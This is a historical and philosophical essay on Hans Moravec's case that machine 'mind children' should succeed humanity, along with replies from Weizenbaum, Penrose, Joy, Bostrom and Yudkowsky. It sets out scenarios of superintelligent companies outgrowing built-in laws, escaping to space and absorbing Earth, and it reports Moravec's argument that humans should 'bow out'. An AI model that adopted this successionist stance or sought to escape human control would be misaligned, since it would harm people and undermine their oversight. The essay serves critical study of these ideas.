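# Hans Moravec's case for machine successors to humanity, and its critics

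## How Moravec expected machines to replace humans, and why he welcomed it (1988 to 1999)

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who joined Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1980, worked on getting machines to find their own way through rooms. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (published in late 1998 and dated 1999), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence in under fifty years and could then "displace us from existence". He welcomed this because he saw the machines as "mind children", humanity's offspring by culture and design instead of by genes, and he thought people should accept being outlived by them as parents accept being outlived by their children. The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity is now called successionism, a label Moravec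 did not use.

The essays and interviews he published between the books add much detail to his views. The most detailed account of displacement (humans losing first their economic role, then control, and finally their existence as a biological species) is a 1993 essay, a precursor to the chapter of *Robot* with the same title. The essay and the book differ in places, so it matters which text a claim comes from.

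### The forecast

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to do the work of a human retina, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. Because machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected hardware to reach that speed in less than fifty years. He predicted four generations of robots along the way. Those of 2000 to 2010 would have the competence of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Those of the next decade would learn from success and failure, and those of the 2020s would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it. By 2040 robots would reason, understand language, have the general competence of human beings and be designing their own successors.

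The case for succession depends little on the exact dates. It requires that machines be able to do everything humans do, more cheaply, and no longer need humans to improve them.

### Retirement from birth

Moravec began his 1993 essay by arguing that capable robots would displace human labour so broadly that the average workday would have to shrink to practically nothing to keep everyone employed. For a time, people might live by amusing one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing. Moravec saw a flaw in this arrangement. People who sell services can buy food today because humans who work in the primary industries spend their wages on services, which robots would not do. As humans left those industries, the money spent on essentials would stop returning to service workers. In the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy.

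Shareholders would still collect dividends, so somebody could buy the goods. But Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate depending on the spending of a hereditary class of owners. James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should get stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Moravec preferred to extend an existing institution. American social security already moves money from workers to retirees, and he expected general taxes to help fund it once the baby boomers stopped working. Taxes on robot companies could do the same, and the government could then gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He deliberately kept the word "pension", since the plan was for the "comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

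Moravec thought people would take to a life with little work. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate worked an afternoon to eat for several days, and he read the oil-rich Gulf states and comfortable Switzerland as signs that prosperity without much toil makes societies calm. He called the result "Paradise with plumbing". He was blunter about the alternatives when he spoke to Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He saw "no alternative but retirement" and, despite his "free-market reflexes", thought redistribution was the only answer.

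### Companies that want to obey the law

The pension would last only as long as fully automated companies kept paying for it, and they would be far more intelligent than the people they supported. In the 1993 essay, Moravec gave humans several ways to control these companies, one of which was to deny robots the vote. He expected "few qualms" about this, because enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role.

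The main safeguard was to shape the companies' goals. Moravec imagined a corporate mind in two parts, with a powerful planner that works out what could be done and much simpler modules that score each possible outcome as good or bad. He suggested building the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, into the scoring modules, so that the company "will have no desire to cheat". Today this would be called a proposal for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what its makers or humanity want. He expected "creative interpretations" of the rules at first, which would require a period of tuning. If a company still went wrong, "police" clauses would have lawful companies jointly withhold services from it or use force against it. Antitrust clauses would make an overgrown company split into competitors.

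In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair failures in the first, and that the whole system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec conceded. He said everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and their laws, which he called "the most important thing humanity ever does". In the essay, Moravec also mentions without alarm that companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and nudge people about "like adults redirecting toddlers". That is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends entirely on how people vote.

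By the time of *Robot*, Moravec called the two sorts of machine "tame" and "wild" superintelligences. People create the tame ones and induce them to protect and support humans, though he promised this protection only "for a while" and on condition of "diligent maintenance". The wild ones are beyond human constraint, and in his view the future belongs to them.

### Exes

Moravec described two ways wild machines could arise even if every company on Earth had the law built into it. Both involve leaving the planet.

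Moravec expected that some humans would want to become machines, and he wanted this for himself. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) called being upstaged by our artificial progeny "disappointing". He thought a long life would lose much of its point if one spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. His remedy was to move one's mind from the brain into a machine, which he called "downloading" and people now call uploading. But an uploaded human would not be bound by corporate law and could grow into something dangerous, so in the 1993 essay Moravec proposed a bargain. People who stayed on Earth could improve their biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live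 on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom and a severance payment big enough to set up a homestead in space. Voters might also let an emigrant leave behind a copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

Companies take the other route and put laboratories among the asteroids, pushed there by high taxes on dangerous plants and the need for huge research projects. Sometimes the parent firm on Earth fails and leaves its research division running with no one in charge. The division rarely encounters situations in space where its built-in laws apply, and those laws matter less and less as it rebuilds itself without direction from human voters. Platt quotes Moravec calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

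Moravec calls both former humans and former companies "Exes". Exes redesign themselves freely, trade inventions, merge, and sometimes fight. Anything that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", meaning that others take its matter and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stay too long on Earth before becoming Exes. A few might escape to open space, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under the birds. Others could negotiate good terms for their own absorption in advance.

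Moravec most plainly described what would happen to people who never leave in Platt's profile. Machines in space, free to develop at their own pace, would outstrip the tame ones and turn all nearby matter into computing material, and the region they occupy would grow until it reached Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, adding that the takeover would be "swift and painless". Humans would not know what had happened to them. In an excerpt from his draft book *The Age of Mind*, printed with Blair's interview, the expanding region travels as fast as any warning of it. It absorbs whole biospheres and keeps them as simulations whose inhabitants may not notice the change.

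Much of this is peaceful. People buy the first household robots because they like them, voters set the taxes, and emigrants leave with money in hand. Moravec thought Exes would use their superintelligent foresight to settle most quarrels by compromise or merger, since fighting wastes energy. But lawful companies would use force to put down a rogue, and he thought that someone on Earth secretly trying to become a machine could lead to "very ugly confrontations". The end also involves force. It would be "painless" for the humans on Earth, but they would not have agreed to it and by then could do nothing to refuse it.

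### The marsupials and the price of staying alive

*Robot* also describes a much shorter route to human extinction, without wild machines or space travel. Bill Joy (2000) later quoted the passage as a warning in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Ten million years ago, Moravec wrote, sea separated South America from North America, and marsupials filled the southern continent. When the isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". Humans would die out because they could not afford these resources, even though the robots had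 nothing against them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subsistence bundle of food, energy and living space for the whole human population costs 1, the population's pension is fixed at 5, and robot industry produces 100. Output then doubles three times, to 800. Because the robot industries bid for the same land and energy, the price of the bundle rises in proportion to output, to 8. The pension is still 5, so it is no longer enough for the population to live on, even though no one has cut it. If the law had set the pension at 5% of output, it would have grown to 40 and would still buy five bundles.

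Moravec's answer in the book is close to the second arrangement. Real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, and taxes on robot labour could support humans "in high style", "perhaps for a long while". Human survival would then depend on tax law. In the example, humans live as long as their share stays above 1% of output, but someone would have to defend even that small share. In the 1993 essay, Moravec expected that taxes would increasingly be local, and that communities which taxed too heavily would drive the corporations away and lose their revenue. He considered this a healthy lesson in modesty, but it also gives each community a reason to undercut the others' taxes.

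The essay and the book also seem to conflict on prices. Moravec predicted in 1993 that manufactured goods would become too cheap to be very profitable, but in *Robot* he predicted that the necessities of life would become unaffordable. Both forecasts can be right if labour and know-how become almost free while energy and space stay scarce. In that case, cheap manufactured goods would do little to help someone who had been outbid for farmland.

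### Why he welcomed it

Moravec scattered his reasons for approving of all this over a book synopsis, interviews and essays. Put in order, they make an argument of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligent machines are our progeny. People build them, in *Robot*'s words, "in our image and likeness", and the machines learn what they know from us.
2. They carry on what matters in us. They are "ourselves in more potent form".
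3. Biological humanity will sooner or later meet a catastrophe that it cannot survive.
4. Progress towards such machines cannot be stopped.
5. Therefore we should give the machines every advantage, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

The first two premises and the conclusion appear almost together in the synopsis of *Robot*. They rest on a theory of inheritance from Moravec's earlier book, *Mind Children*. There he held that humans inherit both genes from their parents and a fast-growing body of culture stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Machines already do part of the work of sustaining that culture. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He thought the present partnership between genes and minds served minds poorly, because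 a person's genes usually survive in offspring and relatives, while much of what the person has learned is lost at death.

The third premise comes from the talk with Platt, where Moravec listed the dangers of climatic shifts, an unstable sun, incurable disease and a large meteor or comet. The fourth appears in both that talk and *Robot*. The book calls intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because every step towards them brings someone profit or advantage. Moravec told Platt that people like himself were like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and that most of us would starve if technology went into reverse.

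He offered two further replies to anyone who found this bleak. First, he told Platt that robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Second, he argued that the machines may bring us back. Minds of that size could easily re-create human civilisation down to the atom, and would want to because of their interest in their own origins. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) concluded that the present moment is almost certainly such a re-creation already. He added that the re-creations need not be accurate. Some would be "artistically enhanced", and he thought our own moment was most likely a complete fabrication.

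### From prediction to approval

Most of what Moravec wrote about succession is forecast. He expected machines to reach human level, take over human work, escape human control in space, and outgrow Earth. His approval is a separate matter, since one could accept every forecast and still regard the outcome as the worst thing that could happen. The passages on marsupials and on mind children describe the same event, in which a better competitor takes over the resources that an older species lives on. No one thinks the success of the placentals compensated the marsupials for their loss. If the human case is different, it must be because of the first two premises.

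Moravec did not think that descent from humans was enough to make a machine a worthy heir. His rogue corporation is also humanity's progeny, built and taught by people, but he wanted other companies to suppress it, by force if need be. His argument therefore needs two further claims: that the machines that actually replace humans will hold whatever is worth preserving in humanity, and that preserving it makes up for the loss of the humans. The first is a question of fact and the second a question of value.

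His own writings disagree on the question of fact. *The Age of Robots* is hopeful. Exes live long and remember everyone they have dealt with, so a reputation for decency is useful, and Moravec expected former humans to remain "humanly decent". He imagined each Ex with a seldom-altered "constitution" of basic principles that would preserve its character through many redesigns. But the constitutions evolve too, and those that work better spread, so decency lasts only as long as it helps. *Pigs in Cyberspace*, written a year earlier, follows an uploaded human into a market where everybody has to earn computing time. A human mind with its simulated body is like someone in a deep diving suit among dolphins. To keep up, it drops the body, then the senses, and then replaces its mental processes with better ones bought from AIs. The resulting mind may be wonderful, Moravec wrote, but "could in no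 sense be considered any longer human". If competition does this to minds that began as human, it is hard to see why minds that were never human would keep more of what makes us human.

Moravec says less about what is valuable, but he plainly prized the range of things a mind can do and find out. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" he asked Platt, who reported him as incredulous that anyone would want it. People who share that taste may not mind successors unlike us, so long as they are more interesting, but Moravec gives no reason to accept replacement to those who care about particular people or about there being humans at all.

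Neither of the remaining premises justifies preferring successors to protectors. The prospect of a comet is a reason to want protection, which tame superintelligences might provide. It favours successors only if the machines cannot be kept tame. Inevitability is even weaker support, because if nothing people do can alter the outcome, advising them to help the machines along is pointless. Moravec also did not consistently believe that people had no say in where they were going. He told Platt that crafting the machines' laws would be humanity's most important work, and he closed *Mind Children* by saying that evolution, Richard Dawkins's blind watchmaker, had produced creatures with enough foresight to guide it.

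In December 2000, eight months after Joy's essay, Moravec (2000) repeated, nearly word for word, the passage about bowing out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. One of the few changes was to call the machines humanity's "best chance" for a long-term future instead of its "best hope".

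## The first critics and Bill Joy's warning (1989 to 2003)

By the time Moravec repeated his advice about bowing out, critics had been attacking his ideas for more than ten years. A reviewer for *Analog* (1999) quotes him recalling that *Mind Children* had many nice reviews, but that "an angry few brandished words like 'horrific,' 'nightmare' and 'immoral'". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, published in *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser (1989) pointed out that other popular books of the time recorded the loss of species, whereas Moravec looked forward to new ones. Two of the harshest critics, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the mathematician Roger Penrose, objected for quite different reasons.

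### Weizenbaum on people as machines

Weizenbaum, an MIT professor, wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later became a fierce critic of AI. He was born to Jewish parents in Berlin in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany at thirteen. In Platt's paraphrase, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum explained the comparison himself in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, in a late-1990s conversation with Bernhard Pörksen. Pörksen reminded him that he had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and asked what a robotics professor had in common with the Nazis.

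Weizenbaum granted that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror. He worried about the idea that a person is only an information-processing machine. Nazi propaganda had helped to legitimise the murder of Jews by portraying them as vermin. He thought machine metaphors worked in a similar way, in that they "destroy reverence for man, rendering his possible end seemingly bearable". He refused to debate whether anyone could build Moravec's robots, because the idea was already damaging how people see themselves.

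The analogy is unfair in one important respect. The Nazis called other people vermin in order to kill them, whereas Moravec described everybody, himself included, as a pattern of information that he wanted to save. But Weizenbaum was right that a metaphor can change how a reader reacts. A reader told that robots will outbid humans for food will want to know how to prevent it, but she probably won't if the same event is described as her children outliving her.

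### Would anybody inherit?

In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, Penrose (1990) twice used the word "horrific" about uploading. In the scene that disturbed him, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and its replacement, and the surgeon removes each layer once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference. Penrose did not trust this test because a person might well fail to notice the loss of a small piece of brain, and as the surgeon took more, less of the person would remain to notice anything. Awareness could fade entirely, whatever the computer went on to do.

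Penrose's broader complaint was that Moravec took "strong AI" for granted, the view that thought and consciousness are nothing but computation. He described two alternatives. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, held that a computer might reproduce everything the brain does and still feel nothing. Penrose himself believed that conscious thinking depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. Each view implies a different future:

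| View of the mind | Could computers match human abilities? | Would they be conscious? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines overtake humans |
| Searle's | Yes | No | Machines that feel nothing overtake humans |
| Penrose's | No | No | Computers remain tools |

Searle's view is the most damaging to Moravec's argument. Moravec's forecast that machines will displace people does not require the machines to be conscious, since a company that feels nothing can still outbid a person for farmland. But his approval of that outcome does seem to require it. Parents can accept being outlived because somebody they care about goes on living. If the machine heirs feel nothing, there is nobody to inherit, and consciousness on this planet, as Penrose put it, "will have surrendered to being ruled by insentient robots". AI systems now do a great deal of work that in 1990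 seemed to need human understanding, which counts against Penrose's position. It does not help decide between strong AI and Searle's view, because both predict the same behaviour.

In *Hello, HAL*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) reviewed *Robot* and two similar books for *The New York Times*. He enjoyed the forecasts as "good knockabout stuff" but thought Moravec wrote "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible things about consciousness". According to Tech Monitor, he also faulted all three books for relying too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a human's. He called Searle's Chinese Room argument "devastating". In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside the room think they are talking to a fluent speaker, but the person inside doesn't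 understand the conversation. Searle argued that computers also just follow rules, and that following rules cannot produce understanding.

Moravec (1999) replied within days in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*. He estimated that the person in the room would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that such a person is a cog in a vast paper machine, and that any understanding lies in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Programmers routinely treat one pattern in a computer's memory as a number and another as text or sound, so Moravec saw no reason why a pattern could not also be a belief or a feeling. He made the same complaint to *The New York Review of Books* in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999).

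His reply weakens the Chinese Room, because we can infer little about the whole system from the person's ignorance. But it does not establish that the system understands Chinese, let alone feels anything. Moravec also mentioned a harder objection, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If consciousness depends on interpreting a pattern in the right way, then a rock's jostling particles are conscious under some interpretation. Putnam thought this absurd and gave up the theory, while Moravec kept the theory and accepted its conclusion about rocks.

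Jim Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, had already seen a problem with this concession. If everything already has a mind, he asked, why should robots work to turn the universe into mind? Holt was joking, but the problem is serious. To argue that machine successors would be conscious, Moravec relied on a theory in which a lifeless asteroid, suitably interpreted, already contains any mind that robots could build out of it. If so, filling space with successors adds nothing of value, and it is hard to say what anyone would lose if humans and robots both died out.

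Moravec made a simpler argument to Platt, asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it claims to be and seems to be. Nobody could prove it either way. That uncertainty is a good reason to treat such a robot kindly, but not a good reason to let robots replace beings who certainly are conscious.

### "No species should accept extinction without a fight"

Moravec's own list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, has eighteen entries, from *Publishers Weekly* to *Nature*. Robert Killheffer (1999), writing in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, was one of the few reviewers to consider humanity's displacement itself. A lifelong AI enthusiast, he had cheered when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The "cool, rational part" of him followed Moravec's argument and agreed with it in principle, but he still strongly resisted it. He wondered whether this was only nostalgia for a future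 among the stars, and decided, without much certainty, in favor of resistance: "No species should accept extinction without a fight". He noted that Arthur C. Clarke had been as calm as Moravec in a 1962 essay, where Clarke asked why a species should expect to be immortal when no individual is.

Killheffer also asked why anyone would choose this future. He thought people might decline to build the robots, or build them so they could not take over.

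More than 300 people came to a symposium at Indiana University on March 6, 1999, to hear experts discuss whether intelligent machines meant the end of humanity. Gary Chapman reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* that believers in strong AI dismissed the common revulsion at being replaced as "species chauvinism". The charge may be fair against someone who thinks that only humans can matter, but it does not apply to someone who doubts that the machines feel anything or who wants to go on living.

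Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, thought Moravec and Kurzweil ignored economics. The companies that build robots wanted mechanical arms and hands for narrow jobs, not general intelligence. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Texas, thought it important to investigate what the mind is, but said that knowing how to split atoms does not oblige anyone to build a nuclear arsenal. He would have kept the knowledge and been careful about building machines with it. A year later, Bill Joy proposed limiting the knowledge as well.

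### How Joy came to *Robot*

Joy was the chief scientist and a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, and much of the software that ran the early internet came out of his work on the Unix operating system. In *Wired* in April 2000, Joy traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Searle that humans would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him most.

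The passage is about what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. If people let the machines make the decisions, they would hand them over gradually, because the machines' decisions worked out better, until society was so complex and dependent that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If humans kept control, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need everybody else's labour. That elite might kill the rest if it was ruthless. If it was kind, it would feed them, find them hobbies and treat their discontent, and they would live like domestic animals. Kurzweil doesn't reveal until the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the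 reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered that Kaczynski had written it. Around the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*, which gave him more material to try on them. He called this material "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". He quoted Moravec's story of the marsupials, including the qualification about taxes. He also cited Moravec's plan for laws requiring robot industries to be "nice", and his warning about how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot".

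The comparison is effective because an enemy of technology and one of its warmest admirers described much the same future. Moravec's pensioners, supported from birth by companies far cleverer than they are, live rather like Kaczynski's domestic animals. When Joy raised his worries with Danny Hillis, who had built a pioneering parallel supercomputer, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Moravec had told Platt the same thing. This is little comfort to anyone who accepts Kaczynski's argument, because in his account people lose control by getting used to each step.

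Joy left out nearly all of Moravec's reasons for welcoming machine successors. He did not explain the theory of cultural inheritance behind the phrase "mind children", or mention the catastrophe Moravec expected and the hope of being re-created. He called the marsupial passage a "textbook dystopia", and a reader who knew Moravec only from Joy's essay could easily miss that Moravec was recommending this future.

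### From faster computers to relinquishment

Joy's own argument starts with hardware. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to end around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace transistors, persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it doubles twenty times in thirty years, roughly a millionfold increase. Joy gave the same figure for 2030 and thought it enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

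He then argued that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (machines on the scale of molecules) differ from earlier dangerous inventions because they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, so small groups could do it. After twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, Joy said they were "not nearly there yet" and concluded that engineers overestimate their design abilities. Self-copying makes design flaws more dangerous because every copy will have them.

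Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. One was to leave Earth, but most people would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The other was to build defences. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularised nanotechnology, wanted a kind of immune system to protect the biosphere from runaway replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would fail in the same way or arrive too late.

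Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies judged too dangerous and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into an international commitment. He wanted a similar verification system on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protections for companies' trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests are easy to detect and the new technologies have no clear line between military and commercial uses.

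### What Joy's argument leaves standing

Moravec could have accepted most of Joy's forecast, including the end of humanity. Joy's scepticism about engineering mainly challenges Moravec's confidence that humanity would first have a long and comfortable retirement. It also weakens one of Moravec's reasons for approving of machine successors, which is that they will carry on what matters in us. Whether they do depends partly on how they are designed, and people who struggle to write reliable software should not be sure of building heirs with the right values.

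But warning that humans may die out does not refute Moravec, who had already accepted that outcome. To refute him, Joy needed to show that the successors would not be worth having, and he devoted very little of his essay to this. He thought an uploaded mind would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He gave no argument for this, though he could have found one in Moravec's own account of an uploaded mind giving up its human parts to stay competitive. He did repeat Drexler's remark that replicators able to wipe out life might be superior "in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable. This is the best reply to Moravec in the essay, but Joy applied it only to nanotechnology.

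The question of value was still open when John Messerly (2003) published *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, which he called a critique of Joy's "pessimistic futurism". The title welcomes what Joy had complained about. Someone who defends succession in this spirit can grant that humans will become unnecessary, then ask why this is bad if something better follows. Joy had mostly assumed that it was bad. That was no weakness to readers who already wanted humans to survive, but it gave Moravec's sympathisers no reason to change their minds.

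### "Essentially zero"

Moravec answered Joy in person on April 1, 2000, at a Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded a notice naming the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as organiser. Kevin Kelly, one of the speakers, wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question was serious despite the April Fools' Day date. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists the other participants as Kurzweil, the astronomer Frank Drake, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. An attendee recalled in a mailing-list message, *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, that Koza supported Joy on relinquishment, while Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil opposed it.

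Moravec told the audience that the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones.

He also thought the danger was manageable. He compared it to dynamite, which in effect reproduces itself because people pass on the knowledge of how to make it. Society has developed ways of coping with bombers, much as organisms evolved immune systems once other organisms began to eat them. If somebody released an engineered disease, it might do "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would work to stop it as had created it.

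This account is sensible for dynamite, but it assumes that enough people survive the first attack and have time to respond. Joy doubted that they would if the weapons could copy themselves. Moravec also mentioned uploading as a way to escape engineered diseases: people could "just become non-biological". Under his theory of the mind, the person would survive uploading. But Joy feared that humanity would be lost in the process, so for him uploading was closer to what he wanted to prevent.

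Others thought the future less fixed than either man did. John Seely Brown and Duguid replied that Joy could see the technological juggernaut clearly but not any controls on it. Raj Reddy, who founded the institute where Moravec worked, predicted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* that society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. Companies have since invested far more than that in AI.

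Moravec's point about competition explains why no company can safely stop alone. It does not rule out governments stopping all of them together, and Joy believed governments had already done something similar with biological weapons.

### The treaty Joy relied on

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay. The treaty had no inspectors to detect such violations. Negotiators were trying to add a verification system when Joy was writing, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

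Still, the treaty partly worked. The United States destroyed its stockpile, most countries never built one, and governments that want such weapons have to hide them. "Essentially zero" is therefore too strong as a general rule about dangerous technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, is a better model for what he had in mind, because its inspectors visit commercial plants.

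But biological weapons were unusually easy to give up. They earned no profits and added little to the power of a country that already had nuclear weapons, whereas every company that can replace a worker with a robot has a reason to want one. The Soviet Union also cheated on the treaty for about twenty years, and the rest of the world survived. If a single runaway machine could be fatal, as Joy's argument about self-replication implies, a ban would have to stop every cheat. Relinquishment might still have delayed the danger, but people who shared Joy's fear had reason to look for a way to make the machines safe, which is the aim of alignment.

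## Alignment as an alternative, and whether successors would share human values (2001 to 2022)

Moravec expected the future to belong to machines that outgrew their built-in laws. From about 2001, a few writers asked whether people could choose what those machines would value. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had helped found an AI research institute, described how to design a benevolent mind that might far exceed our own. That May, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was circulating a draft essay on where competition between advanced minds might lead.

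Neither man thought less of a mind for running on silicon, so the charge of "species chauvinism" doesn't fit them. Both wanted to know what the machines would care about and whether the machines would be conscious.

### What competition rewards

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued against what he called the Panglossian view that we can trust evolution to keep heading somewhere good because it has led from microbes to minds and civilisation. One problem is that only survivors can hold this view. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligence evolved, intelligent beings on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken record of success, so they could infer very little about the odds from it.

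Bostrom then described how progress could continue and still end badly. Suppose people upload their minds and make copies, and engineers learn to split minds into modules for tasks such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different people. Uploads that rent the best modules will outperform those that insist on doing everything themselves. Eventually even decisions about one's personal life go to a specialised module, and there may be no whole minds left. If none of the resulting systems is conscious, the economy could be enormously rich with nobody to benefit. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them only drudgery, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

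Moravec had imagined something very similar in *Pigs in Cyberspace* and thought the result might be wonderful. Bostrom's essay gives a reason to doubt this: competition selects for output, and the most productive arrangement may not feel anything.

Bostrom argues that competition hasn't already done this to us because humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Because people reproduce slowly, wealth has grown faster than population and left a surplus. Uploads could double their numbers in days, which would push average income down towards subsistence and bankrupt any welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income. Even a slight handicap would then matter. In an invented example, two groups of uploads start out equal in size, and those who keep their hobbies grow by 10%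 a month while those who give them up grow by 11%. After 500 months, the hobbyists would make up about 1% of the population.

Play and art might survive anyway as ways of showing off, but Bostrom thought this a weak hope. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird has the resources to grow it, and much human display works the same way. He argued that advanced minds could let auditors inspect them directly, which would take fewer resources than such displays. He also thought some wasteful displays weren't worth preserving, such as the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competing for prestige by destroying their own wealth.

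Winning also does not show that the winner deserved to win. Bostrom wrote that if a plague killed every mammal, that would prove the germs fitter but would not make their victory a good thing. Likewise, the placental mammals' victory over the marsupials in Moravec's story does not show that the outcome was good.

Bostrom granted Moravec's first premise, that the machines are our progeny, but disputed the second, that they carry on what matters in us. He argued that competition could strip this away even from minds that began as human. His argument also weakens Moravec's appeal to catastrophe. Bostrom agreed that humanity faces extinction risks, but he thought the greatest came from technology, including self-improving AI with badly chosen goals, so building successors as insurance against extinction could add to the risk.

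Bostrom claimed only that nobody had grounds for confidence in a good outcome, not that the bad one was likely. Even if the bad outcome was the default, he thought people could change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that live as we would want minds to. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could manage it. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine, but he admitted that it might also be an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove.

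### One missing value

Bostrom worried that minds would lose their values through competition. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that most possible machines would lack the right values from the start. He wrote that a future not shaped by goals derived in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

His main example is a mind with nearly all of our values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about pleasant feelings but not about what they refer to would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. One that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. In each case the future is close to worthless, even though almost everything we value is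 in place.

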